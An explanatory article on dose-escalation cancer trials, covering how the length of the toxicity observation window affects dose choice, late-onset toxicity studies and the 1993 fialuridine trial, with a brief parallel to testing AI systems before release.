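# Late-onset toxicity and the length of the observation window in dose-escalation trials, with the parallel to AI releases

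## What a dose-escalation trial observes, and for how long

A dose-escalation trial is usually the first study of a new cancer drug in people. Investigators give a low dose to a few patients, watch them for severe side effects over a fixed period, and give the next few patients a higher dose if the results allow it. The aim is to find a dose for the larger trials that follow. These first studies, called phase I trials, usually enroll 10 to 50 patients (Zhou and Ji, 2020, *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs*). Most participants have advanced cancer that has progressed despite standard treatment, and the trial may be the last treatment available to many of them.

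Some harms appear only after the fixed observation period ends. If investigators observe patients for four weeks before choosing the next dose, a side effect that begins in the third month comes too late to affect their choice.

### Why the dose rises in steps

Before the trial, nobody knows how much of the drug a person can tolerate. Animal studies suggest little more than a starting dose that should be safe. For chemotherapy, investigators have traditionally assumed that benefit and toxicity both increase with the dose, so too little leaves the cancer untreated and too much may damage an organ. They therefore start with a low dose and increase it toward the useful range.

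Dose increases traditionally get smaller as the dose rises. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) describes the usual sequence as increases of 100, 67, 50, 40 and then 30 to 35 percent. From a start of 10 mg, that gives doses of roughly 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 mg. This caution means that patients given the lowest doses may receive too little drug to help them. The first trial of imatinib, a leukaemia drug, enrolled 83 patients across 14 dose levels.

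### The terms of the trial

A cohort is a small group of patients, often three, who receive the same dose. A cycle is one repeat of the treatment schedule, commonly 21 or 28 days. Cancer Research UK's *Treatment cycles and courses of treatment* explains that in each cycle, patients take a drug or a combination of drugs and then have time off for the body to recover.

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect that counts against raising the dose under the trial's written plan, or protocol. Clinicians grade side effects on a standard scale where 3 is severe, 4 is life-threatening and 5 is fatal, and a DLT is usually grade 3 or worse. The exact definition varies by trial. *Carboplatin, gemcitabine, and mifepristone for advanced breast and recurrent/persistent epithelial ovarian cancer* defined a DLT as a toxicity of grade 3 or higher that began in the first cycle, was at least possibly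 related to the drugs and did not resolve within 72 hours. It excluded grade 3 anaemia. It also excluded a grade 4 shortage of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection, if the shortage lasted fewer than five days without fever or infection.

The observation window is the fixed period after first treatment in which a toxicity can count as a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). In many cancer trials it is 28 days. A patient who completes the window without a DLT is recorded as having had none, even if a toxicity appears later.

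A trial's target toxicity rate is the probability of a DLT it accepts within the observation window. Le Tourneau and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 33 percent. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) note in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* that some trials have gone as high as 40 percent. The choice depends on the disease, the alternatives open to patients and how serious the listed toxicities are.

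The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose whose DLT probability is at or near that target. In this reference, and in most of the statistical literature, the MTD is a dose that patients can tolerate. Le Tourneau and colleagues point out that trials in Europe and Japan have instead used the name for the lowest dose that is too toxic, and have then recommended the dose one level below it.

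An MTD depends on the trial's observation window because it is defined by the probability of a DLT within that window. Suppose a dose causes a DLT in 25 percent of patients within 28 days and in 45 percent within six months. If the target is 25 percent, this dose is the MTD for a 28-day window but is far too high for a six-month one.

### One escalation, day by day

The most common dose-escalation design is the 3+3. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) traces it to a book chapter from a clinical pharmacology course in Brussels in May 1972. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* found it in about 74 percent of the trials it collected from 2020 to 2022, down from 88 percent in an earlier review.

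In the 3+3 design, investigators treat three patients at a dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the next three patients receive the next higher dose. If one has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose, and escalation continues only if none of them has a DLT. Escalation stops if two or more patients at a dose have DLTs.

Suppose the window is 28 days and one eligible patient arrives each week. The first three patients start on days 0, 7 and 14. On day 20 all three are well, but they have completed only 20, 13 and 6 days of follow-up. Each is a pending patient, meaning one who has had no DLT so far and has not finished the window. The investigators cannot yet say that the cohort had no DLTs, so they cannot raise the dose. They close enrolment until day 42, when the third patient finishes, and turn away the patients who arrive on days 21, 28 and 35.

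The second cohort starts on day 42 at the higher dose. One of its patients has a DLT on day 60. The trial still has to wait for the other two patients to complete their observation windows, because a second DLT would stop the escalation.

| Cohort | Dose level | Patients start on days | DLTs | Last window ends | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 7, 14 | 0 of 3 | Day 42 | Go to level 2 |
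| 2 | 2 | 42, 49, 56 | 1 of 3 | Day 84 | Treat three more at level 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 84, 91, 98 | 0 of 3 | Day 126 | Go to level 3 |

After 18 weeks the investigators have treated nine patients, turned away nine others and cleared two dose levels. With a 12-week window they would have had to turn away eleven patients during the first cohort alone. Zhou and Ji use the term "complete-data design" for any method that, like this one, requires every earlier patient to finish the window before the next dose assignment. They object that the pauses delay both the drug and care for people whose disease may be getting worse quickly.

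### The continual reassessment method

The 3+3 design uses only the results from the current dose, while the continual reassessment method (CRM) fits one curve to the results from all doses. Before the trial, the investigators write down a prior guess of the DLT probability at each dose. In a commonly used version, the curve is p = (prior guess)^exp(β), where p is the DLT probability at that dose and β is a single unknown number. At β = 0 the probabilities equal the guesses; a positive β lowers them all and a negative β raises them all. *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine*, a leukaemia trial, started from guesses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.33 and 0.50 for five doses, with a target of 33 percent. If β were 0.3, these would fall to about 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.39, and the fifth dose would be closest to the target. If β were −0.3,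 they would rise to about 0.11, 0.18, 0.25, 0.44 and 0.60, and the third dose would be closest. In the Bayesian form, the statistician starts with a probability distribution for β, updates it after each patient or cohort, and averages the curve over it to estimate p at every dose. The next patients receive the dose whose estimate is nearest the target, usually with extra safety limits such as a ban on skipping untried doses. The calculation requires knowing whether each patient had a DLT, so the ordinary CRM is also a complete-data design. The time-to-event version removes that requirement by giving pending patients partial weight.

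### How the first cycle became the window

The usual observation window is the first cycle of treatment. This convention dates from when nearly all new cancer drugs were cytotoxic chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells and whose severe side effects tend to come early. According to *New light on chemotherapy toxicity and its prevention*, bone marrow suppression is deepest 7 to 14 days after treatment, and mouth sores typically begin after 5 to 7 days. A window of three or four weeks is long enough to observe both.

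Other features of chemotherapy favored judging doses by first-cycle toxicity. Patients received a limited number of cycles, so new harm had less chance to build up after the first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adds in *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) that toxicity rose steeply with the dose, and that patients and doctors accepted a great deal of it because they had no effective alternative. Jaki and colleagues note that first-cycle toxicity also gives investigators an immediate measure and keeps the trial short.

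Phase I trials were poorly suited to testing the assumption that toxicity comes early. Le Tourneau and colleagues observe that most patients with advanced cancer do not stay in these trials for long, so the trials largely miss chronic, delayed and cumulative effects, whatever the design. The old trial reports may include few late toxicities partly because few patients were still under observation.

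### Treatments that do not fit

Targeted drugs act on particular molecules that a cancer depends on. Patients often take them daily and continue until the cancer becomes resistant or the side effects become intolerable (Postel-Vinay, 2015, *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity*), which can take months or years. Moderate diarrhoea that a patient might tolerate for two weeks can become a reason to stop the drug if it never goes away. Severe toxicity can also come late. Postel-Vinay's group analysed 36 trials of targeted drugs and found that more than half of the severe toxicity appeared after the first cycle.

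Immunotherapies prompt the immune system to attack cancer, but it may also attack healthy organs. Wages, Chiuzan and Panageas (2018), in *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents*, cite a pooled analysis of 576 melanoma patients who took the immunotherapy nivolumab. The median time to onset ranged from 5.0 weeks for skin reactions to 15.1 weeks for kidney reactions. Even the shortest median is longer than a 28-day window. However, the figures cover side effects of every grade, many of which would not have counted as DLTs, so they are better evidence about when side effects appear than about how many dose decisions a longer window would have changed.

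Radiotherapy breaks the assumption in another way. A course of treatment can last several weeks, and the irradiated tissue may scar or lose function months or years after the last session. A four-week window that opens on the first day of treatment could close before the patient has received the full dose.

The European Medicines Agency recognised the mismatch in its *Guideline on the clinical evaluation of anticancer medicinal products* (2023), which advises developers that they may need to handle DLTs differently for drugs that are not cytotoxic. Some researchers still defend the first-cycle window, including Postel-Vinay and her colleagues, who documented its failings. They recommended that investigators consider later toxicities when choosing a dose, but continue to time escalation by the first cycle. They argued that a longer wait would raise costs and delay patients' access to effective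 drugs.

### Slow, rare and use-dependent harms

A trial can miss a harm for reasons unrelated to the length of its observation window. Three cases should be separated because each calls for a different remedy.

Some harms take time to develop, such as kidney inflammation that begins in the fourth month of immunotherapy. Investigators can find them by following the same patients for longer, provided the patients stay in the trial.

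A small trial will probably miss a rare harm, even one that appears within days. If a reaction affects one patient in 100, a trial of 30 patients has a 74 percent chance of seeing no case at all (0.99 to the power of 30). If the reaction always comes in the first week, following those patients for a year instead of a month would not help, but enrolling more patients would. Small numbers also make estimates of common harms imprecise. Jaki and colleagues calculate that when one patient in a cohort of three has a DLT, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8 to 90.6 percent.

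A use-dependent harm arises only when people use the product in a way that the trial did not include. They may take it with food or another medicine, or have a failing liver that clears the drug slowly. For example, the FDA approved the lung cancer drug ceritinib at 750 mg once a day, but its reviewers worried about the effects on the stomach and gut. Because food increases the body's uptake of the drug, they asked for studies of lower doses taken with a meal. A longer or larger trial under the same conditions would not have measured the effect of a meal. Investigators have to vary the conditions, and the FDA now recommends early study of food, interacting medicines and, where relevant, organ impairment. Phase I trials also usually exclude people who are not fit enough to take part, although doctors will later prescribe the drug to such patients.

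A harm discovered late was not necessarily slow to develop. Suppose doctors first report a liver injury two years after a drug's approval. The injury may take two years to develop. It may also develop within a week but in only one patient in 20,000, or occur only when the drug is taken with a medicine that recently came on the market. A longer observation window would have caught the injury only in the first case, and only if the window had lasted two years.

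The same distinction applies to AI systems. Developers test a system for a limited time, release it, and sometimes discover a capability or a harm only afterwards. Longer observation before each wider release might have revealed it, or it might have been too rare, or too dependent on new uses, for waiting to help.

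## How much toxicity appears after the first treatment cycle

Investigators keep recording side effects after the observation window closes, but Jordan, Spicer and Sarker (2018), in *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials*, note that these later ones rarely reach the published report. Several groups have since counted them from patient records, and the results depend on whether they count toxicities, patients affected or risk per cycle. More than half of severe toxicities may occur after the first cycle, even though fewer than a fifth of patients have their first severe toxicity then, and the risk in any single later cycle may still be small.

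### Targeted drugs

*Phase I trials of molecularly targeted agents* (Postel-Vinay et al., 2011) reports toxicities from 36 trials. It covers every patient who took a targeted drug in a phase I trial at two cancer hospitals, the Royal Marsden in Britain and the Institut Gustave Roussy in France, between January 2005 and July 2008. These 445 patients had 57 grade 3 or 4 toxicities, 24 in cycle 1 and 33 later. Half of the patients had their worst toxicity after cycle 1.

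Severe toxicity was less frequent per cycle after the first cycle. The patients received 1,566 cycles in all. If each patient had one first cycle, 1,121 were later cycles, which gives about 5.4 severe toxicities per 100 first cycles and 2.9 per 100 later ones. Later cycles account for most of the severe toxicity because there were more of them. The rate of mild toxicity barely changed, with about 1.3 grade 1 events per first cycle and 1.4 per later cycle.

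The group saw no sign of harm building up with repeated doses, and almost no severe toxicity after the sixth cycle. These results are only weakly reassuring, because median treatment lasted 55 days. Half of the patients had therefore stopped before the end of a second 28-day cycle, and few could have remained by the seventh. The study also pooled patients at all doses, including low ones that might never cause severe harm.

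*Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities* (Postel-Vinay, Collette, Paoletti and co-authors, 2014) reports a larger study led by the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer, a research network. It draws on records from 54 completed trials, each testing a targeted drug on its own. The trials enrolled 2,084 evaluable adults with solid tumours between 1999 and 2013. The researchers recorded every toxicity in the first six cycles that was at least possibly related to the drug. They counted 936 severe toxicities in cycle 1 and 1,087 in later cycles, so about 54 percent appeared after the first cycle, close to the share in the earlier study.

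However, the first severe toxicity came after cycle 1 in only 18.6 percent of patients, or about 388 people. The other 700 or so late events were further toxicities in these patients or in patients who had already had one in cycle 1. The count of patients is more useful for choosing a dose, because a trial records only whether each patient had a DLT, and a second severe toxicity in the same patient would not change that record. Even 18.6 percent probably overstates the share of patients with missed DLTs, since protocols don't count some grade 3 events as DLTs.

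The division of toxicity between early and late cycles is similar in the two studies, but the overall rates differ widely. The 2014 figures amount to 45 severe toxicities per 100 patients in cycle 1, about eight times the 2011 rate. Differences in drugs, doses and record-keeping could all contribute to this gap. The share of toxicity that appears late therefore looks more reliable than any estimate of the absolute risk.

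Postel-Vinay and colleagues also measured how much of the planned dose patients received. In cycle 1, 15 percent of patients received less than three quarters of it, and in later cycles 16 to 19 percent did. Doctors interrupted or reduced treatment throughout, often for toxicities that would not have counted as dose-limiting under any protocol.

Mark Ratain, a cancer pharmacologist at the University of Chicago, thought the analysis was sound, but he pointed out in *Redefining the primary objective of phase I oncology trials* (2014) that advanced cancer itself causes many of the symptoms that investigators attribute to a drug. Fatigue and abnormal liver tests are common in these patients with or without treatment. This is a bigger problem for late events than for early ones, because the cancer has usually had longer to progress. Fatigue, which Postel-Vinay gave as an example of a toxicity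 that appeared mainly in later cycles, is among the hardest to attribute to the drug. Ratain also objected that chronic toxicity is not new, since oncologists had for decades used several standard chemotherapy drugs that damage nerves, the heart or the kidneys in proportion to the dose.

### Targeted drugs compared with chemotherapy

If Ratain is right, late toxicity should appear in chemotherapy patients too. At Guy's Hospital in London, Jordan and colleagues compared the records of 67 patients who had taken combinations that included chemotherapy with those of 60 who had taken a single targeted drug. All 127 had entered phase I trials between 2006 and 2016.

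Chemotherapy patients had more side effects overall, averaging 8.5 each over six cycles, compared with 5.7 for patients on targeted drugs. The timing of severe effects was almost the same. Among patients who had a grade 3 toxicity, the first one came after cycle 1 for 58 percent of those on chemotherapy and 60 percent of those on targeted drugs.

Only five patients on targeted drugs had a grade 3 toxicity, so the second percentage represents three people. The chemotherapy figure is more reliable, at about 14 of 24, but it is biased because the researchers had no consistent record of abnormal blood tests that caused no symptoms. Falling blood counts are a typical early effect of chemotherapy, so leaving them out would make its toxicity look later than it was. The comparison was also between drug combinations and single drugs, and a combination can be more toxic for reasons unrelated to the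 type of drug.

Of the 17 events that Jordan and colleagues classed as dose-limiting, seven came after cycle 1, three in patients on chemotherapy and four in patients on targeted drugs. They concluded that late toxicities should inform the dose of targeted drugs in particular, but I see little reason in these figures to single those drugs out. Their fatigue data also differ from Postel-Vinay's. Of the 60 patients on targeted drugs, 25 had fatigue in the first cycle and 20 had it later.

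Many patients in both groups left early because their cancer progressed or they could not tolerate the treatment. Only eight of the 60 patients on targeted drugs completed six cycles, compared with 21 of the 67 on chemotherapy. This makes simple counts of late toxicity hard to interpret, because a patient who leaves after the second cycle is counted the same as one who completes the fifth without toxicity.

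### Risk per cycle and cumulative incidence

One remedy is to estimate the risk in each cycle among patients still being treated. That risk can fall from cycle to cycle while the cumulative incidence, the probability of having had at least one severe toxicity by a given time, keeps rising. For example, if the risk of severe toxicity at some dose falls from 25 percent in the first cycle to 2 percent in the sixth, the cumulative incidence over the six cycles could still reach 52 percent.

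These figures look contradictory, but they answer different questions. Risk per cycle is the chance that a patient who begins a cycle without having had a severe toxicity will have one before it ends. Cumulative incidence adds up everyone who has had one so far, so it can only rise or stay level. To calculate it, multiply together the chances of getting through each cycle safely and subtract the result from 1:

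cumulative incidence after six cycles = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)(1 − r₅)(1 − r₆)

r₁ is the risk in cycle 1, r₂ the risk in cycle 2, and so on. The table follows 1,000 imaginary patients who stay on treatment unless they have a severe toxicity. The risks are invented to show one example of a smooth decline.

| Cycle | Patients with no severe toxicity so far | Risk in this cycle | Cumulative incidence at its end |
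|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 750 | 17% | 38% |
| 3 | 623 | 11% | 45% |
| 4 | 554 | 7% | 48% |
| 5 | 515 | 4% | 51% |
| 6 | 495 | 2% | 52% |

Phase I trials aim for about a 25 percent risk of severe toxicity in the first cycle. A dose that meets this target is considered tolerable, but a patient who stays on it for six cycles has roughly an even chance of a severe toxicity. Investigators who extended the observation window to six cycles would also have to reconsider the target risk.

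The risk per cycle can fall even if the drug does not become safer for any particular patient. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients are sensitive to a drug and have a 60 percent risk of toxicity in each cycle, while the other 70 have a 5 percent risk. The overall risk in the first cycle is 21.5 percent. Most of the sensitive patients have toxicity in that cycle, so the risk among patients who have not yet had it is 13.4 percent in the second cycle and 8.9 percent in the third. Doctors also lower the dose for patients who tolerate the drug poorly, which would reduce later risk further.

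The risk in a late cycle is also hard to estimate, because few patients reach it. In the study by Jordan and colleagues, eight patients on targeted drugs completed six cycles, so a single severe toxicity among them in the sixth cycle would have raised the estimated risk from zero to 12.5 percent. The patients who remain are unlikely to be typical, since people who tolerate a drug badly tend to stop taking it.

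The 52 percent in the table is the risk for a patient who stays on the drug for all six cycles, but some patients leave earlier. If 40 percent of the patients still free of severe toxicity had left after each cycle because their cancer had grown, about 36 percent of the original 1,000 would have had a severe toxicity during treatment. That is closer to what phase I investigators see, but the 52 percent figure matters more to patients for whom the drug works, because they will keep taking it.

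### Immunotherapy

The best case for keeping the usual window comes, perhaps surprisingly, from immunotherapy. In *Delayed immune-related adverse events in assessment for dose-limiting toxicity*, Kanjanapan, Day and colleagues (2019) reviewed 352 consecutive enrolments in 21 early trials at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. They applied each trial's own definition of a dose-limiting toxicity to every event after that trial's window closed.

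Two dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) occurred during the observation windows. After the windows closed, 20 patients had 24 events that would have counted as DLTs if they had occurred sooner, 12 times the number recorded during the windows.

The researchers nevertheless supported the conventional window for decisions about raising the dose. They based this on a broader group of side effects, those that led doctors to give steroids or hormone replacement or to delay or stop the treatment. Patients were most likely to have their first such effect in the first four weeks, when the odds were about three times those for the rest of treatment (odds ratio 3.13, 95 percent confidence interval 1.95 to 5.02).

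This does not fully settle the question, because the broader group includes many effects too mild to be DLTs. Nearly all the events that would have counted against a dose came late. The median time to a first significant side effect was also longer than the 28-day window, at 146 days for patients on a single immunotherapy and 32 days for those on a combination. Early risk can be high even when the median onset is late because, as in the table above, four weeks of higher risk can contribute fewer events than many months of lower risk. Wages and colleagues give similar delays for the immunotherapy pembrolizumab, with median onsets from 1.3 months for liver inflammation to 3.5 months for diarrhoea.

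The low total is a better defence of the window. Adding the 20 patients with late events to the two early DLTs gives at most 22 in 352, or about 6 percent. That is far below the usual target toxicity rate, so a longer window would probably not have changed most dose decisions. Late events could still have clustered at one dose of one drug, which would not be visible in the pooled figure. Six late events would be a reason to lower a dose if they all occurred among 20 patients at that dose, but not if they were spread over 21 trials.

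### Fialuridine

In all of these studies, late toxicity made doses harder for patients to tolerate, but in a 1993 trial at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), it killed five of the 15 participants. The drug was fialuridine, a treatment for chronic hepatitis B, a lasting viral infection of the liver. Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. The virus takes it up when copying itself, which makes the copying fail.

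This was a hepatitis trial rather than a cancer trial. Investigators had already given people fialuridine, or a related drug that the body converts into it, for two to five weeks. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), which the US health department commissioned from an independent committee of experts, describes the sequence of trials.

| Trial | Patients | Planned treatment | During treatment | Afterwards |
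|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related drug, 1989–90 | 12 | 4 weeks | Nausea and fatigue | One death from liver failure, cause uncertain |
| First fialuridine trial | 43 | 2 weeks, repeated in four patients | Few side effects except at higher doses | Three deaths among the four who repeated treatment, causes disputed |
| Second fialuridine trial, 1992 | 24 | 4 weeks | Mild, brief side effects | One death, later attributed to the drug |
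| Final NIH trial, 1993 | 15 | 24 weeks | Mostly mild side effects for 8 weeks | Seven patients with liver failure, five deaths |

The 1992 trial was careful by the standards of the time. Investigators tested four doses in six patients each and reviewed each dose before starting the next. They wanted to treat for longer but kept to 28 days because they had little long-term animal data. Every patient finished the course without a change of dose, and all completed six months of follow-up. In the three higher-dose groups, virus levels in the blood fell by 70 to 95 percent. The virus usually came back after treatment stopped, which gave the investigators a reason to try six months of the drug.

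One patient from that trial, a 59-year-old man, finished his course in early September 1992. He felt well at a visit that month, then developed fatigue, nausea and numb feet. In November he had his gallbladder removed, against the advice of the NIH doctors. He died on January 6, 1993, with liver failure and a build-up of lactic acid in the blood. The investigators blamed his death on complications of the operation. According to the Institute of Medicine, they found the case puzzling enough to discuss it with regulators, pathologists and every patient who joined the next trial.

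That trial began in March 1993. The investigators reported it in *Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine (FIAU)* (McKenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995). Patients took either 0.10 or 0.25 mg per kilogram of body weight daily and had examinations and blood tests every one to two weeks. Both doses were well below those in the earliest fialuridine trial. Eleven of the 15 patients had taken the drug the year before.

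By early June the first ten patients had increasing nausea, vomiting and cramps. Virus levels had also fallen in all ten and become undetectable in six. On June 22 the investigators met the sponsor, Eli Lilly, and decided to continue for another week. Three days later, in the 13th week after his first dose, a patient arrived at a local hospital with a failing liver. He had stopped taking fialuridine 17 days earlier. The investigators recognised that his case resembled that of the man who had died in January, and they halted the trial the next morning.

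Stopping the drug came too late for most of the ten patients who had taken it for more than two months. One man had no new complaints when doctors examined him on June 26, and his liver was still working well. He died on July 16. Seven of the ten developed liver failure. Five of them died, three after liver transplants, and two survived with transplants. The other three had mild liver damage. The five patients who had taken the drug for less than a month had no symptoms. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that fialuridine had probably damaged mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, throughout the body.

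Doctors detect liver damage by measuring enzymes that leak from injured cells, but these enzymes can also rise when the immune system clears hepatitis B. The investigators had seen such rises in 1992 and taken them as evidence that the drug worked, so they left the main enzyme out of the rules for reducing the dose. Including it might not have helped, because it rose less than twofold on average in the seven patients with liver failure, according to the Institute of Medicine. The investigators also believed that half of a dose left the blood within one to four hours. A more sensitive test, ready only in mid-June 1993, put the figure at 28 to 30 hours.

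Reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen the deaths. An FDA task force reanalysed the three earlier trials, assuming that the drug had caused every suspicious event. It found that enzyme levels had at least tripled in 24 of 79 patients, and it identified ten illnesses or deaths that might have signalled damage to the liver or pancreas. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the FDA faulted the researchers for letting optimism blind them to the drug's side effects. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the animal studies alone should have kept fialuridine out of human trials.

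The Institute of Medicine rejected the worst-case method because many of the earlier patients had AIDS or additional liver infections, or were taking other toxic medicines. Under that method's assumption, almost any drug for a serious disease would look dangerous. Its committee also compared the deaths in each trial with the number expected from the patients' illnesses. Only the final trial stood out, and all of its deaths came after the investigators had stopped it. The committee concluded that nothing known at the time should have prevented the disaster. Its point about the enzymes is persuasive, since enzyme levels did not track the fatal damage. The January death is harder to dismiss, because a fatal late toxicity had appeared during six months of follow-up and the investigators attributed it to something else.

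Fialuridine also shows the difference between following patients for longer and treating them for longer. Patients in the 1992 trial were followed for six months but took the drug for only four weeks. One man took 1,353 mg in those four weeks with little more than mild nausea. In 1993 a woman died after taking 551 mg over a longer period, or 666 mg counting her earlier course. Comparisons like this suggest that the length of treatment mattered more than the total dose, but the Institute of Medicine cautioned that there were too few patients to separate the effects of duration, total dose and repeat exposure.

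Fast enrolment increased the number of people harmed. Because the NIH doctors already knew most of the eligible patients, the first ten started treatment within a month, between March 23 and April 21. When the first patient's liver failed, the other nine had already been taking the drug for more than two months. To protect them, the investigators would have had to wait about 13 weeks after the first patient started before treating anyone else, and nothing in the earlier trials had suggested they should wait that long.

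## Setting the length of the observation window

Investigators have to set the observation window in the protocol before they know when the drug's toxicities will appear. The European Medicines Agency advises them to base it on laboratory and animal data and, where possible, on studies in healthy volunteers. They also need to consider how often patients take the drug, how long they stay on it and how quickly new patients enroll.

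### What the choice depends on

The team needs at least a rough idea of onset times, which often comes from related drugs. The median onset time is a poor guide because a window of that length misses half the cases. Kidney reactions to nivolumab, for example, had a median onset of 15.1 weeks. If the same fraction of the remaining cases began each week, a 4-week window would include about 17 percent of the reactions and an 18-week window 56 percent. To include 90 percent, the window would have to be 50 weeks long.

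The treatment schedule matters because some harm builds up with each dose. *Dose Finding Studies for Therapies with Late-Onset Toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a trial of a radioactive drug for mesothelioma and ovarian cancer. Patients received one dose at the start of each six-week cycle, and the window ran to day 43, when the second dose was due. That was long enough to show the effects of a single dose but not of repeated doses. An 18-week window would cover three doses and follow each for at least six weeks. Closing it at 14 weeks would save four weeks but leave only two weeks of observation after the third dose.

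A long window is less useful if few patients reach its end. In the 2011 study by Postel-Vinay's group, median treatment lasted 55 days, less than half of 18 weeks. If 40 percent of the patients without a DLT left after each cycle, only 36 percent would complete three cycles, and a team would have to enrol eight or nine patients at each dose to get three complete records. Life expectancy also limits the window. The FDA's *Oncology Therapeutic Radiopharmaceuticals* (2025), a draft guidance on radioactive cancer drugs, recommends that follow-up before choosing a dose for later trials match the expected timing of toxicities or the patients' median life expectancy, whichever is shorter.

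The recruitment rate determines how many patients are pending at once. If one patient joins every two weeks and the window is 18 weeks, about nine will be pending at any time. In a rare-cancer trial where one patient joins every 20 weeks, each would finish before the next arrived, and the long window would hardly slow the trial.

### The cost in time

Barnett and colleagues consider a trial of up to 30 patients in ten cohorts of three, with a window of three six-week cycles. If each cohort must finish before the next starts, the trial takes 10 × 18 = 180 weeks, or about three and a half years. If a new cohort enters every six weeks, the tenth starts in week 54 and finishes 18 weeks later, in week 72. In general:

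time if cohorts wait = number of cohorts × window

time if cohorts overlap = (number of cohorts − 1) × interval between cohorts + window

The table applies these formulas to ten cohorts, with six weeks between cohorts when they overlap. The last column counts the patients who could still be pending when the investigators choose the tenth cohort's dose.

| Window | Cohorts wait | Cohorts overlap | Pending at the last dose decision, if cohorts overlap |
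|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 60 weeks | 60 weeks | 0 of 27 |
| 12 weeks | 120 weeks | 66 weeks | 3 of 27 |
| 18 weeks | 180 weeks | 72 weeks | 6 of 27 |
| 52 weeks | 520 weeks | 106 weeks | 24 of 27 |

Each extra week of observation adds ten weeks to the trial if each cohort waits for the previous one to finish its window, but only one week if cohorts overlap. Extending the window from one cycle to three therefore adds 120 weeks if cohorts wait and 12 if they overlap.

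Waiting also means turning patients away. If three eligible patients arrive every six weeks, nine arrive during each 18-week window and only three of them can join. By the time the tenth cohort starts, the investigators will have enrolled 30 people and turned away 54.

Overlapping cohorts avoid this, but the investigators have to choose doses before they have all the results. When the second cohort starts, the first has completed only a third of an 18-week window. With a one-year window, the investigators would choose nearly every dose without a complete record from any patient.

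These totals apply when the three patients in a cohort start on the same day. If one patient arrives every two weeks instead, the third starts four weeks after the first, and the trial takes 220 weeks with waiting or 76 weeks with overlap.

### Why a longer window needs a new target

Lengthening the window without changing the target makes the standard stricter, because patients have more time to develop a DLT.

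The trial in Barnett and colleagues' example had a target of 0.30 for the first cycle. They assumed that the risk falls to a third of its previous value in each later cycle, so a patient at the target dose has a risk of 0.30 in the first cycle. If there is no DLT, the risk is 0.10 in the second cycle and about 0.033 in the third. The chance of a DLT at some point in the three cycles is:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.033 = 0.391

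The second term is the chance that a patient's first DLT occurs in the second cycle, and the third term is the chance that it occurs in the third cycle. A dose that exactly meets a target of 0.30 over one cycle therefore has a DLT risk of 0.391 over three.

If the team kept the target at 0.30 for all three cycles, it would look for a dose with a first-cycle risk of about 0.22. The next table shows how this affects the choice of dose. The first-cycle risks come from one of the scenarios that Barnett and colleagues used to prepare their simulations, and the three-cycle risks follow from the same formula. Doses are in megabecquerels (MBq), a unit of radioactivity.

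| Dose | Risk in the first cycle | Risk over three cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 MBq | 15% | 21% |
| 2.5 MBq | 20% | 27% |
| 3.5 MBq | 25% | 33% |
| 4.5 MBq | 30% | 39% |
| 6.0 MBq | 35% | 45% |
| 7.0 MBq | 40% | 50% |

The MTD is 4.5 MBq if the target toxicity rate is 30 percent in the first cycle, or 39.1 percent over three cycles. If the target is 30 percent over three cycles, 2.5 and 3.5 MBq are about equally close to the target, so patients in later trials would receive a dose 22 to 44 percent lower.

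The figure of 0.391 depends on how quickly the risk declines. If the risk halved each cycle, the equivalent three-cycle target would be 0.45. If it stayed constant, the target would be 0.66, which few doctors or patients would accept. A team converting a first-cycle target to a three-cycle one has to guess the rate of decline before treating anyone.

A three-cycle toxicity target does not replace a separate first-cycle safety limit, because a dose could meet the target while causing nearly all of its harm in the first few weeks. Barnett and colleagues included such a limit in some of their simulations. It ruled out a dose, and all higher ones, if three of the first three patients, four of the first six, or five of the first nine had a DLT in the first cycle.

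### Which target is right

Barnett and colleagues chose 0.391 to be consistent with conventional trials, but noted that many of the original proposals for longer windows had used 0.30 for the whole period. They left the choice in any real trial to the clinicians.

The argument for converting the target is that doctors settled on 20 to 33 percent from experience with first-cycle toxicity. Patients in those trials also had later toxicities, which the target did not count. Raising the target for a longer window keeps the accepted dose about the same and adds information about later toxicity. The argument for leaving the target at 30 percent is that patients experience the later toxicities as well as the early ones. For someone who will take a drug for a year, a 39 percent chance of severe toxicity in the first 18 weeks may be too high, even if the older method would have produced the same dose.

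The choice depends largely on whether a lower dose works less well. The FDA notes that for many targeted drugs, doses below the MTD may be about as active and cause fewer toxicities. Ratain cites a trial of temsirolimus in kidney cancer that found weekly doses of 25, 75 and 250 mg equivalent. In slides on its dosage guidance, the FDA gives the example of trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries chemotherapy to cancer cells. A trial randomly assigned lung cancer patients to 5.4 or 6.4 mg per kilogram. Tumours shrank in 58 percent of patients on the lower dose and 43 percent on the higher one, and lung inflammation affected 6 and 14 percent respectively. The tumour results came from only 52 and 28 patients, so the lower dose may not be more effective, but nothing in these results suggests it is less effective.

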